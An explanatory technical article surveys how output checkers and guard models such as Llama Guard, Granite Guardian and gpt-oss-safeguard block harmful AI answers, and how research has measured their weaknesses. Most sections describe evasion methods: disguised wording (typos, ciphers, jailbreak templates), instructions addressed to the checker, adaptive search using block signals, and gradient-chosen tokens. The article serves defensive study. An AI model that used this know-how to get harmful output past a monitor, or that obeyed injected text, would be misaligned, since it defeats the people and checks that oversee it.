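# Checkers that block harmful AI answers, and how well they withstand jailbreaks and prompt injection

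## What an answer checker does and where it sits

An answer checker is software, separate from the AI model, that judges the model's answers before or while the user reads them, so that the service can stop harmful text. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon all run or sell such checkers because training a model to refuse dangerous requests usually works, but people keep finding wordings that get the model to answer anyway. Whether those wordings also get past the checker depends largely on what the checker reads, when it reads it, and how many harmless answers the service is willing to block by mistake.

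### The path of one request

When a user types a question into a chat service, a classifier called an input check first labels it safe or unsafe, and an unsafe question never reaches the main model. If the question is labeled safe, the main model writes an answer, which may be a refusal because its developers trained it on curated examples to decline certain requests. The answer checker then examines whatever the model wrote and returns a verdict, usually a score. Finally, a gate made of ordinary program code acts on the verdict by releasing the answer, cutting it off, replacing it with a notice or rerouting the request.

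Many checkers are guard models, which are language models trained to label requests or answers as safe or unsafe under a policy. Others are collections of smaller classifiers. Microsoft describes the filter in Foundry, its platform for building on AI models, as a set of classifiers that run alongside the main model. For both kinds of checker, someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the verdict counts as unsafe. By default, the filter blocks requests and answers of medium or high severity and allows those of low severity, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering in Azure AI Studio*. Lowering the threshold reduces misses, which are harmful exchanges the checker lets through, but increases false positives, which are harmless exchanges it flags.

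A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a user output the safeguards should have prevented. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* that an attempt should count as a success only if the request passes the input filter and a harmful answer passes the output filter. Earlier evaluations mostly attacked the model without filters, so their success rates probably overstate how often attacks succeed against a whole service.

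Prompt injection is a different attack, in which a model is given text as data but treats it as an instruction. For example, an assistant reading its user's email might open a message containing an order to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) studies this threat to agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as mail clients and web browsers. In this setting, the attacker plants the instruction in something a tool returns, and the user is the victim. Prompt injection matters for answer checkers too, because they also read text as data, and that text may contain instructions.

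### What separation gains and what it leaves open

A language model generates each word based on everything before it in the conversation. Jailbreaks exploit this by building up a context, such as a story, a claim of authority or a long run of innocent questions, in which the harmful answer becomes a likely continuation. A separate checker has its own training or instructions and only one task, which is to label the text, so a role-play that works on the main model won't necessarily work on the checker. The attacker now needs wording that gets a harmful answer from the model and also gets that answer past the checker. These goals conflict, because the checker can often recognise an answer that is plain enough to be useful.

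Xin and colleagues tested how much a filter helps against TAP, an automated attack in which one language model keeps rewriting a prompt until another model complies. The attack succeeded against Mistral-7B, a small open model, in 97.6% of cases without a filter and 28.4% with OpenAI's moderation filter. They also report that at least one of their six filters could detect nearly every jailbreak technique they tried, but this result is less convincing because one of the six, PromptGuard, also flagged every harmless prompt in the study.

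Still, an attacker who can steer the main model can influence the answer the checker reads. The attacker can try to make the model write in code words or add a sentence aimed at the checker. A guard model is itself a language model, so it can continue the text it is given instead of labeling it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten public guard models and found that two sometimes produced harmful content instead of a label.

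Separation can also deprive the checker of information. Code words that a user defines in the question look harmless to a checker that receives only the answer. For this reason, Anthropic moved to exchange classifiers, which read the answer together with the conversation (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++*). The degree of separation varies widely between systems, from a second language model with its own instructions to ordinary code that does not interpret language.

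### Finished answers and streaming answers

Chat services usually show an answer while the model is still writing it, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. But many checkers were adapted from tools for moderating human posts, which arrive complete, and they judge best when they have the whole text. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, call checking the whole answer at once full detection. A service that relies on it must either make every user wait until the answer is finished or show the text first and withdraw it later if the checker flags it. Showing the text first creates what Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, call an exposure window, a period in which unsafe text may be on the screen before it is withdrawn.

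If a checker blocks an answer after part of it has been sent, that part can be removed from the screen, but the user may already have read or copied it, and a receiving program may have stored it. The harm depends on what was sent. Half a set of instructions may be useless, or it may contain the one step the reader was missing.

AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes for checking streamed answers on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. In the default, synchronous mode, the system scans each chunk of the answer before sending it, which adds some delay. In asynchronous mode, the system sends chunks immediately and scans them in the background, so users may see harmful text before the system detects it and blocks the chunks that follow. Microsoft (2023) warned of the same risk when it introduced asynchronous filtering, and restricted the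 feature to approved customers.

According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company may hold back the stream for a user who appears to be violating its policies and run extra checks first. If the answer fails them, the user sees none of it. This keeps suspected users from reading part of a harmful answer before it is blocked, without slowing the service for everyone else, but it does not stop a first-time attacker who has not yet raised suspicion. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that blocks can also arrive late for organisations whose data it does not retain, with an error that may appear in the middle of a streamed response.

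The research alternative is to train a checker on incomplete answers from the start. Li and colleagues built a monitor that checks each token as the model writes it and ends the answer after counting a set number of harmful tokens. The monitor was nearly as accurate as a checker that reads the whole answer, though it saw only 18% of the tokens on average. Its macro F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, was above 0.95. Harmful answers in their data run to about 415 words, so 18% is roughly 75 words. The test conditions were favorable, because most of the answers came from an existing safety dataset or from a model with its refusals removed, not from attackers writing against this monitor. The token labels are also rough, since the procedure marks every noun, verb and adjective in a harmful sentence as harmful.

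Kavumba and colleagues train their checker, StreamGuard, to predict how harmful a partial answer is likely to become. For each partial answer, they had several models write possible continuations, had an existing guard model score each completed text, and used the average score as the training target. The opening words of dangerous instructions contain nothing objectionable, but their target is already high because most continuations are harmful. On 813 unsafe answers, the largest version stepped in on time in 92.6% of cases, late in 2.5% and never in 4.9%. The figures for Qwen3Guard-Stream, an Alibaba guard model built to detect the point at which an answer has already turned unsafe, were 89.9%, 2.2% and 7.9%. "On time" means by the end of the first unsafe sentence, so a user may have read nearly all of that sentence even when the checker succeeds.

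Streaming also makes false positives harder to control. A checker that scores every token has hundreds of chances to be wrong in a single answer, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that one flag blocks everything that follows. If a checker wrongly flagged one harmless token in 10,000, and the errors were independent, it would cut off about 5% of harmless answers 500 tokens long. Designers therefore look for repeated evidence before blocking. Kavumba and colleagues require two unsafe verdicts in a row, and Anthropic's probes average their scores over neighbouring tokens. Each rule lets a little more text through before the checker blocks the answer.

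### Why most flags are wrong when harm is rare

Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. Its checker catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.05% of the harmless ones. It therefore catches 95 harmful exchanges, misses 5, and wrongly flags about 5,000 harmless ones. This means that 95 of its roughly 5,095 flags, or about 1.9%, are correct.

The general formula, which Abbasi and colleagues use for their own detectors, gives the precision, the share of flags that are right:

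precision = (p × c) / (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of exchanges that are harmful, c the share of harmful exchanges the checker catches, and f the share of harmless ones it wrongly flags. With p at one in 100,000, false positives far outnumber correct flags. On a test set that was half harmful, the formula would give the same checker a precision of 99.9%. Overlooking this difference is the base-rate fallacy. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) describes it as a detector with high nominal performance raising many false alarms because malicious events are rare.

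The 100 harmful exchanges and the 95% are invented for this example, but the 0.05% is close to a real figure. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's system flagged that share of live queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a month-long trial. Some of those flags may have been correct, so when harm is rare, the false-positive rate is at most about 0.05%. The first version of the system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added refusals on 0.38% of 5,000 sampled conversations. At that rate, the example would have about 38,000 false alarms.

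Published tests tend to obscure how many false alerts a detector would raise when attacks are rare. Abbasi and colleagues found that in eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or misbehaving agents, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. They then calculated that their own detector, which ranks a hijacked session above a normal one about 88% of the time, would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one if 2% of sessions were hijacked. The ratio would be far worse if only one session in 100,000 were hijacked.

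Raising the threshold does not easily solve this problem. For half the flags in the example to be right while the checker still caught 95 of the 100 harmful exchanges, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless exchange in 105,000, roughly a fiftieth of its current rate. A higher threshold would let more harmful answers through long before it reached that point. Developers often start by deciding how many harmless answers they are willing to block, then set the threshold to match and measure how many harmful answers the checker still catches. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated several of their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations.

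A precision of 2% may be quite acceptable for blocking. The checker stops 95 of 100 harmful exchanges and wrongly blocks one harmless exchange in 2,000. That seems reasonable if the harm is help with a weapon that could kill thousands, but it would be absurd for mild rudeness. A single flag is very weak evidence about the person behind the exchange, because about 98 of 100 flagged exchanges are harmless. OpenAI's practice is consistent with this. Its *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* tells users that a notice of an extra check does not by itself mean they have broken the rules, and the company cuts off an organisation's access only after repeated high-risk requests.

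Repeated flags are better evidence than a single flag, but false positives do not fall at random. If they did, the chance that two given exchanges from a harmless user would both be flagged would be one in four million. Xin and colleagues paired harmful prompts with harmless ones on the same topics, and five of the six filters wrongly flagged between 5% and 14% of the harmless prompts. One of the wrongly flagged prompts asked for a history of bomb technology. The same biologists and security researchers will therefore keep being blocked, and OpenAI acknowledges that its cyber safeguards may occasionally flag legitimate defensive work.

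The catch rate varies, as the false-positive rate does. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate guard model Young tested, correctly classified 91.0% of prompts from public collections but only 33.8% of 145 prompts written for the study. Young suspects that the public prompts had leaked into the model's training data. The new prompts may also have been harder, since many disguised a harmful request as business or research. Either way, a figure like 95% applies only to the wordings tested, and an attacker can try others.

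### What the attacker controls

The usual attacker in this field controls only text and has no access to the checker's score, training data or code. The attacker sees only whether the service blocked something, but even that is useful. When Xin and colleagues let their automated attack use the moderation filter's verdict as it searched, its success rate rose from 28.4% to 88.3%, and the average number of rewriting rounds rose from 2.0 to 3.4. The filter still stopped some attacks that would have worked on the model alone, but far fewer. They call the experiment preliminary, and it covers one attack, one small model and one filter. It suggests that tests against attackers who ignore the checker are a poor guide to how it performs against attackers who study it. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations, of which one tested attackers who adapt.

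For judging a checker, it is more useful to sort jailbreaks by the weakness they exploit than by how people make them. Researchers often sort them by how they are made, for example by algorithmic optimisation, with a second language model, or over many turns of conversation.

| Attack family | Weakness it exploits | What a defence needs |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised wording | The checker recognises harm in familiar phrasing and misses it in unfamiliar forms | Training on varied disguises |
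| Text addressed to the checker | A guard model may treat the text under review as an instruction | A firm boundary between rules and data |
| Meaning that depends on unseen context | The answer looks harmless without the conversation behind it | A checker that reads both together |
| Harm spread over harmless-looking answers | The checker judges each exchange alone | Monitoring across exchanges and accounts |
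| Automated search using block signals | Every block tells the attacker which wording failed | Limits on repeated attempts |

Automated search can find wordings from any of the other families, but it needs many tries. Sanctions on accounts can therefore hinder it even if the checker's verdicts stay the same, provided that banned users cannot open new accounts. OpenAI asks the companies that build on its models to prevent banned users from doing so. Hiding the block signal would also slow a search, but the harmless users behind most of the flags would then not know why their answer had disappeared.

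## Llama Guard and other open guard models against disguised wording

Meta released the guard model Llama Guard in 2023 for anyone to download and run. Open guards like it are easier to study than commercial checkers, whose terms of service restrict adversarial testing, as Young notes. They are also easier to attack, because anyone can practise on a private copy. Most of them recognise plainly worded harmful requests but miss many of the same requests once someone misspells, encodes or rephrases them. A disguised request that gets past the guard may still fail elsewhere in the service, because the main model may not understand it or may give an answer plain enough to catch.

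### How a guard turns a conversation into a score

A guard model takes as input a list of harm categories, the conversation, and an instruction about which turn to judge, all in one text. It is a language model trained on labeled conversations to predict "safe" or "unsafe" as the next word. Llama Guard follows "unsafe" with a code for the category. The same guard can check a user's request or the main model's answer, depending on the instruction.

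A bare label would leave the operator no threshold to adjust, so guards also provide a score, which comes from the probability of the label. Before choosing a word, a language model gives every word in its vocabulary a number called a logit, and words with higher logits are more likely. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, set out the calculation for their own small guard, which compares only the logits of the two labels:

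P(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + e^(s − u))

Here u is the logit of "unsafe" and s is the logit of "safe". If u exceeds s by 2, the score is 0.88. If the two are equal, the score is 0.5, which is this guard's threshold. The formula doesn't tie the score to the meaning of the text, so a rewording that any human reader would find equivalent can lower u relative to s and move a harmful request below the threshold.

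### From toxicity filters to the guards of 2026

Separate filters are older than today's chatbots. Toxicity filters scored online comments for insults and threats, and by 2018 researchers were studying how to keep dialogue systems from joining in offensive conversations. OpenAI's 2022 moderation model sorted text into categories such as hate, self-harm and violence, and the company improved it by choosing informative examples for people to label. Llama Guard was instead built on Llama 2, a general language model, and takes the category definitions as part of its input.

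In February 2025, Meta's series accounted for 87% of guard model downloads from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models (Bassani and Sanchez, 2025, *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*). The choice has since widened, and in 2026 Oblakov and colleagues compared 35 open guards with between 22 million and 15 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. These include Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, NVIDIA's Nemotron safety models, Google's ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 4, but not IBM's Granite Guardian, which appears in several earlier studies.

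### Fifteen guards against disguised requests

Bassani and Sanchez, who work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested 13 guard models and a general model, Mistral-7B, with two moderation prompts. They took 100 harmful requests from a public test suite, disguised each one in several ways, and counted how many each guard labeled safe. They also put 100 harmless requests through most of the same disguises, to check whether the guards flag disguised requests because they are harmful or only because they are disguised.

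The simplest disguises were typos in the keywords, camouflaged keywords (for example, words with extra spaces) and ciphers. The researchers also wrote veiled expressions by hand, using euphemisms and metaphors, because automatic rewriting often changed the meaning. They also tried jailbreaks that others had designed for main models, including 84 templates, from a public collection, that any request can be inserted into.

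The table compares the most downloaded guard in the study with one of the Granite models. A request counts as missed if at least one variant of the disguise gets it past the guard. For harmless requests, the table gives the range across variants, except for the templates, where it gives averages.

| Disguise | Llama Guard 3 8B: harmful missed | Llama Guard 3 8B: harmless flagged | Granite Guardian 3.1 8B: harmful missed | Granite Guardian 3.1 8B: harmless flagged |
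|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Typos | 20% | 0–2% | 5% | 10–27% |
| Camouflaged keywords | about 30% | 0–21% | 4% | 0–92% |
| Ciphers | 100% | 0–48% | 100% | 0–100% |
| Veiled expressions | 32% | not tested | 6% | not tested |
| Public jailbreak templates | 100% | 8% | 1% | 45% |

Granite Guardian missed far fewer requests with typos or camouflage, but it often flagged harmless requests that had the same disguise. This may be acceptable for camouflage, since few people disguise harmless words, but less so for typos, which everyone makes. The four Granite models in the study flagged between 7% and 62% of harmless requests with typos, although the test put a typo in every keyword, which is more than most people would make. The Granite models missed 3% to 9% of requests with veiled expressions, while the other eleven models missed 21% to 51%.

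Llama Guard 3 8B caught about 90% of harmful requests in the average template. But each of the 100 requests got past it in at least one of the 84 templates, and the same was true of nine of the 15 models. A 90% catch rate is therefore little protection against an attacker who can try dozens of templates.

An attacker with a private copy of the guard can search even more efficiently. Bassani and Sanchez ran an automated search that uses a model's gradients, which indicate how each change to the text would affect the output. Adding a single token chosen this way fooled the guards 44.5% of the time on average. An attacker who doesn't know which guard a service runs, or has no copy of it, cannot run this search directly.

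All these tests covered only requests, not answers. A request that gets past the guard may still fail, because the main model can refuse or misunderstand it. But the 100 harmful requests were blunt, and the guards would probably do worse on subtler harm.

### Why disguises work

Guard models seem to learn the wording of known attacks as well as their harmful content. One published jailbreak hides a request inside nested fictional scenes. All four Granite models missed at most 2% of the harmful requests hidden this way, but in most versions of the jailbreak they also flagged more than 90% of harmless requests. When Bassani and Sanchez reworded the template but kept its logic, the Granite models missed between 29% and 98% of the harmful requests. Most likely, IBM's training data included the original template or something close to it, and the models learned its wording.

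A mistake by Oblakov and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained an early version of their guard on Russian text typed with the wrong keyboard layout, but the training data converted half a dozen characters differently from the test data. That version missed 67.5% of harmful requests disguised this way. After the team corrected the mismatch and rebalanced the training examples, the figure fell to 12.5%. Both changes may have contributed to the improvement.

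A guard may also be worse than the main model at decoding text. Operators usually choose small guards because they have to run one on every exchange, and most guards' training data probably contain few ciphers. In tests on 200 requests, some harmful and some harmless, Llama Guard 3 8B labeled all of them safe in one cipher, and the smaller Llama Guard 3 1B labeled all of them unsafe in another. General-purpose models can often decode such text, so an attacker looks for a disguise that the main model can decode and the guard cannot.

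A stronger guard narrows this gap but is slower. Xin and colleagues included OpenAI's reasoning model o3 among their six filters, and it generally let the fewest jailbreaks through, apart from the filter that flagged everything. It took about 7 seconds per exchange, compared with 0.03 seconds for Llama Guard. A faster option is to block any text the guard can't interpret, which would stop most ciphers but annoy programmers who paste encoded data. Correcting the spelling before the text reaches the guard could help with typos. Neither measure would stop veiled expressions, because they consist of ordinary words.

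Training a guard on disguised examples helps, but disguise still causes more errors. Oblakov and colleagues applied eight disguises to both harmful and harmless training texts, so that the guard would not learn to treat disguise itself as a sign of harm. On a set of paired Russian requests, disguise raised the guard's miss rate on harmful requests from 4.1% to 12.3% and its false positive rate on harmless ones from 5.3% to 13.9%. The worst miss rate, 30.7%, came from informal rewriting, which was not among the disguises used in training. The team tried six rounds of additional data and one change to the training objective, but reducing misses on disguised requests repeatedly increased false positives, or reducing false positives increased misses. Every version was equally small, so they could not tell whether the data or the model's size limited performance.

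Larger guards have the same weakness, but less severely than the models of early 2025. On the same Russian requests, the disguises raised Qwen3Guard-8B's miss rate from 8% to 15%. They raised the miss rate of YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B, the highest-scoring guard in the comparison, from 10% to 21%. However, nobody adjusted the disguises after seeing which ones the guards caught.

### Why benchmark scores mislead

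For their full comparison, Oblakov and colleagues ran each guard on 19 groups of tests and combined the results into one score. YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B came first with 0.764, and Llama Guard 3 8B was fifteenth with 0.663. The newer and larger Llama Guard 4 was eighteenth. The median guard missed about 22% of the harmful items and wrongly flagged about 23% of the harmless ones. Many of the harmless items were chosen to be difficult, so ordinary users would see fewer mistakes.

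The researchers who ran the comparison also built four of the 35 guards and three of the 19 test groups, so it is not independent. Their newest guard, HiveTraceGuard-Pro, came third overall, which is impressive for a model of 0.6 billion parameters, but it dropped to fifth when they counted only the 16 public groups. They report this themselves and include an audit of how much their training data overlap with the tests.

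Developers train guards on public collections of harmful prompts, and researchers build tests from the same collections, so researchers often suspect that training and test data overlap. Young suspects that this overlap explains why Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell from 91.0% on 1,300 public prompts to 33.8% on new ones. The model had the highest overall accuracy in the study, 85.3%, but also the largest drop. The guards did worst on requests presented as corporate business, such as security testing, where 96.8% of their verdicts were wrong.

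Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop in accuracy, 6.5 points, from 56.2% on the public prompts to 49.7% on the new ones. Young suggests that it may suit services that expect new attacks, and it beat Qwen3Guard-8B on the new prompts. But a guard that answered at random would have scored about 50%, so Granite's accuracy had little room to fall. Its errors were also unusual, because it labeled only 12.5% of the harmful prompts safe but was scored correct on just 49.9% of them, which suggests that it gave no readable label for more than a third.

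Some of the drop may come from questionable labels on the new prompts. One example that Young prints asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering. A guard that calls this question safe is arguably right, although Young reports that the annotators agreed closely on the labels. With only 145 prompts, each figure also has a margin of error of about 8 points. The drop for Qwen3Guard-8B is far too large to be chance, but it is unclear how much of it comes from unfamiliar wording, possible training overlap or questionable labels.

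Oblakov and colleagues had their own training data, so they could check it directly for overlap with the tests. At least 27.1% of their Russian prompt-injection test and 21.3% of the prompts in Aegis 2.0, an English safety test, matched training text exactly or closely. Removing the overlapping items barely changed most of their scores. The largest change was on a set of jailbreaks, where the catch rate fell from 80.6% to 78.4% after they removed an entire contaminated category. Overlap is a reason to doubt a score, but it doesn't prove that the score is inflated.

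A test can also mislead without any copied items. The team set aside one set of Russian conversations until the guard was finished. The guard flagged 40 of the 71 harmless answers in that set (56%), compared with 4% and 19% in the two sets used during development. Most guards will make similar unexpected errors in use, because the answers in the reserved set were role-play replies to jailbreak attempts, and real attackers elicit many such replies.

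Studies also disagree about what a guard should flag. In Young's test, Llama Guard 3 8B caught only 21.8% of the harmful prompts, while in Bassani and Sanchez's it caught 99% of the undisguised ones. Young counted every prompt in two jailbreak collections as one the guard should refuse. Bassani and Sanchez counted a guard as wrong if it flagged a harmless request inside a jailbreak template. A guard trained to look for categories of harm will score badly by Young's standard on jailbreaks that set up a role-play without asking for anything dangerous.

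### The same guards inside a whole service

Filters look considerably better when tests cover the complete path from request to answer. Xin and colleagues, from the CISPA research centre in Germany, ran ten jailbreak methods against seven main models, using 417 harmful prompts in ten categories. Five of the six filters they tested examined both the request and the answer, and the sixth, GradSafe, examined only the request. With Mistral-7B as the main model, Llama Guard caught between 74% and 100% of the attempts, depending on the method. Without a filter, the same methods succeeded 42% to 99% of the time. Llama Guard's worst result was with GPT-4o, where it caught 52% of the attempts by one method.

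These catch rates count all attempts, including those in which the main model refused or wrote nothing harmful. The share of attempts that got a harmful answer past the filter is therefore at most the share that the filter did not catch. On Llama-2-7B, for instance, one method got past OpenAI's moderation filter in 57% of attempts, but it produced a harmful answer in only 17% of attempts when no filter was used.

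Much of the difference from the guard-only results comes from checking answers as well as requests. One jailbreak used in both studies hides the request in a programming task. It got 87 of 100 harmful requests past Llama Guard 3 8B when Bassani and Sanchez chose the best variant for each request. When Xin and colleagues used it on GPT-4o, Llama Guard flagged only 39% of the requests but 85% of the answers, because GPT-4o had decoded the request and usually answered in language the guard could recognise. Both checks missed 13% of the attempts. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed about 9%. The comparison between the studies is imperfect because they used different versions of the guard and the attack.

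An attacker who also disguises the answer, or adds text addressed to the guard, gives the main model more instructions to follow, which makes the attack harder to carry out. Xin and colleagues found this kind of trade-off between an attack's success on the main model and its ability to avoid the filters. The crudest attacks were among the most successful against unprotected models and the easiest to detect.

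The filters differed more in their errors on undisguised prompts. In the table, precision is again the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful prompts that the filter flags.

| Filter tested by Xin and colleagues | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 94% | 96% |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 94% | 77% |
| GradSafe | 89% | 98% |
| o3 | 88% | 99% |
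| InjecGuard | 87% | 46% |
| PromptGuard | 50% | 100% |

Xin and colleagues conclude that developers tend to tune filters for high recall and should now work on reducing false positives. The case for this is stronger than it looks from the table, because half of the test prompts were harmful.

The result for Crescendo, a jailbreak that escalates over several turns, is less trustworthy than the others. The study reports that filters detect it well, and Llama Guard flagged 95% of its inputs on GPT-4o. But Llama Guard flagged almost the same share of undisguised prompts, 96%, and the other filters' rates match almost as closely. The input filters may have received the original harmful request instead of the gradual conversation that replaced it. Llama Guard flagged only 11% of the answers, though most of the Crescendo attempts had failed anyway.

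Most of the jailbreaks in the study were also designed before attackers were targeting these filters. Xin and colleagues let only one attack adapt to a filter, and it regained most of its original success rate. The favorable results therefore apply to attackers who reuse known jailbreaks without checking whether the filter catches them. For attackers who keep trying, the guard-only results are probably a better guide to the risk, even though they leave out the main model.

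### When the judge is also unreliable

Like most researchers in this field, Xin and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4, to judge which attacks had succeeded. If the judge is wrong, the reported success rates are wrong too. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four such judges, including Llama Guard 3, with 6,642 labels from human raters, using answers from four open models under five kinds of attack. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges were on average only slightly more accurate than chance, and changing the threshold did not fix this.

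The judge's errors inflate the measured success of attacks that make many attempts. One method in the study generates up to 10,000 answers per request and counts as successful if the judge flags any of them. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 1,000, it would flag about ten in 10,000, so the method would almost certainly appear to succeed even if the model had never produced anything harmful. In one comparison, this method had the highest success rate before *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrected for the judge's errors, and the lowest afterward.

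The human raters labeled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out most plain refusals, which are easy to classify, so the judges' accuracy on all answers would be higher. The study also did not test GPT-4, and the success rates reported by Xin and colleagues may be more reliable than its results suggest. The result for Llama Guard 3 is more worrying for answer checking. Judging and answer checking both require it to sort harmful answers from harmless ones, and it did little better than guessing on answers produced under attack.

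## Whether the text under review can instruct the checker

Many guards receive their rules as text, in the same input as the material they judge, so an attacker can try to write something that interferes with the judging. A crude version is a harmful answer that ends with an order to label it safe. This differs from disguised wording, which only makes the harm harder to recognise.

To instruct the checker, an attacker has to get instructions into the text it reads. If the checker reads only the answer, the attacker has to get the main model to write them. An exchange classifier also reads the attacker's own messages, which exposes code words but lets the attacker give it instructions directly.

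### gpt-oss-safeguard takes its rules as text

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open guard models with about 20 and 120 billion parameters, in October 2025. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) contrasts them with traditional classifiers, which learn from thousands of labeled examples without being given the policy behind the labels. A developer writes the policy in plain language and sends it to gpt-oss-safeguard with the content to be checked. The model reasons about the policy in writing and then gives a verdict. A gaming forum could use it to find posts about cheating, and could change its definition of cheating by editing a sentence in the policy instead of retraining a model.

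According to OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, the policy goes in the system message, which normally holds the instructions of whoever runs the model, and the content to be checked goes in the user message. The policy also sets the form of the verdict, which can be as short as a 1 for a violation and a 0 for anything else. Special tokens mark where each message starts, but the model processes everything as one sequence. The words in the user message have to influence the verdict because the model is judging them, but it is difficult to make the model treat them only as evidence.

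Llama Guard has even less separation, because its rules and the conversation form a single text. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) warned in *Llama Guard* that the model "may be susceptible to prompt injection attacks" that alter or bypass its intended use. They also trained it to apply only the categories listed in its input, by deleting the violated category from some training examples and changing the label to "safe". This makes the guard easy to adapt, but probably also easier to mislead, because text that resembles a rule can change the verdict.

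### What instruction hierarchy training does

The main defence for models that read rules as text is to train them to rank their sources. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued that prompt injection works because models often give a developer's system message the same priority as text from users and web pages. They compared this to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. They ranked the system message first, user messages second, and the results of tools such as web search last. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is compatible with the higher-ranked ones. Otherwise it should ignore the instruction, or refuse if it cannot continue.

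The OpenAI researchers taught GPT-3.5 Turbo this behaviour with synthetic examples. For compatible instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into pieces, placed the pieces at different priority levels, and trained the model to give the same answer it would give to the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one.

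They were stricter about tasks such as translation and summarising, where nothing in the text should change the task. To make training examples, they had a model do the task with an extra warning to treat any instructions in the text as data. They discarded the attempts in which the injection still worked, then removed the warning and trained on the remaining answers. Judging whether content is harmful is the same kind of task, so a checker also needs to treat instructions in the text as data.

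The training improved resistance to attacks by up to 63%, and by up to 34% for kinds of attack absent from the training data. It worked much better than describing the ranking in the system message. Even so, Wallace and colleagues expected their models to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks.

The method has improved since then. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes training on deliberately simple conflicts, such as a system message that allows only "yes" or "no" and a user who asks for something else. A short program can check whether the model followed the rule, so the training does not depend on another language model's judgment. The trained version of GPT-5 Mini was tested on Tensor Trust, a collection of attacks from an online game in which players try to break each other's instructions. It resisted 94% of attacks on rules in the system message,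 up from 86%, and 91% of attacks on rules in the developer message, up from 76%. The preference score for its chat answers fell from 0.46 to 0.40, but this hardly matters for a checker that does not chat with users.

These improved odds do not guarantee that the checker will resist every attack. If each of 50 different attacks had a 6% chance of working and the outcomes were independent, at least one would work about 95% of the time. An operating system blocks a program without privileges regardless of what the program contains, whereas a language model has only learned a tendency to rank one source above another. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that prompt injection is still commonly attributed to the lack of any mechanism that separates instructions from data. It also notes that published training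 methods stop at three or four levels of priority. That limit matters little for a checker, which needs only two levels, one for its policy and a lower one for everything else.

### The injection test in OpenAI's technical report

OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard on examples of conflicting messages, rewarding it for prioritizing the system message over the developer's message, and the developer's over the user's. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports the results of several tests. In the hijacking test, the system message forbids the model to say "access granted" unless the user meets a secret condition, and the user tries to make the model say it anyway. The 20B guard scored 0.512, so roughly half of the attacks worked.

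The table compares both guards with the general models from which OpenAI made them. Higher scores are better.

| Test | gpt-oss-120b | Guard, 120B | gpt-oss-20b | Guard, 20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking ("access granted") | 0.780 | 0.728 | 0.639 | 0.512 |
| Forbidden phrase, rule in system message | 0.912 | 0.807 | 0.793 | 0.642 |
| Forbidden phrase, rule in developer message | 0.909 | 0.789 | 0.661 | 0.439 |
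| Password, rule in system message | 0.965 | 1.000 | 0.947 | 0.930 |
| Password, rule in developer message | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.946 | 0.921 |
| Extraction of the system prompt | 0.832 | 0.993 | 0.881 | 0.867 |

In OpenAI's report, the last column of results for the phrase and password tests repeats the name of the 120B guard. This is presumably a mistake for the 20B guard.

The guards are good at protecting secrets but much worse at withholding a forbidden phrase. For a checker, this weakness matters more than leaking its policy, which is usually of little use to an attacker, because an attacker who can make it output a chosen word can make it output "safe". The guards also did worse than their base models on every forbidden-phrase test, although fine-tuning had made them better classifiers. On an internal test that counts an answer only if the model labels the text correctly under several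 policies at once, the 20B model's accuracy rose from 32.1% to 43.6%. OpenAI says more research is needed to explain the lower forbidden-phrase scores.

However, OpenAI ran these tests with the guards acting as chat assistants, a use it advises against, so 0.512 is not the rate at which injection defeats the guard as a classifier. The guard might do better when classifying, because it was trained to treat the user message as material to judge. It might also do worse, because the attacker in the hijacking test has to overcome an explicit ban, whereas an attacker who wants a "safe" verdict is seeking an answer that is always permitted and usually right.

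OpenAI considers the ranking of instructions less important for these models because end users are not supposed to interact with them. This is not very reassuring when the guard checks a public service, because the user message then contains text that strangers wrote or persuaded the main model to write.

### Obeying the text and judging the wrong text

The hijacking test measures whether a model obeys an instruction that it should ignore. A checker that ignores such instructions can still fail by applying its policy correctly to the wrong text. Either failure can let a harmful answer through, but they need different remedies.

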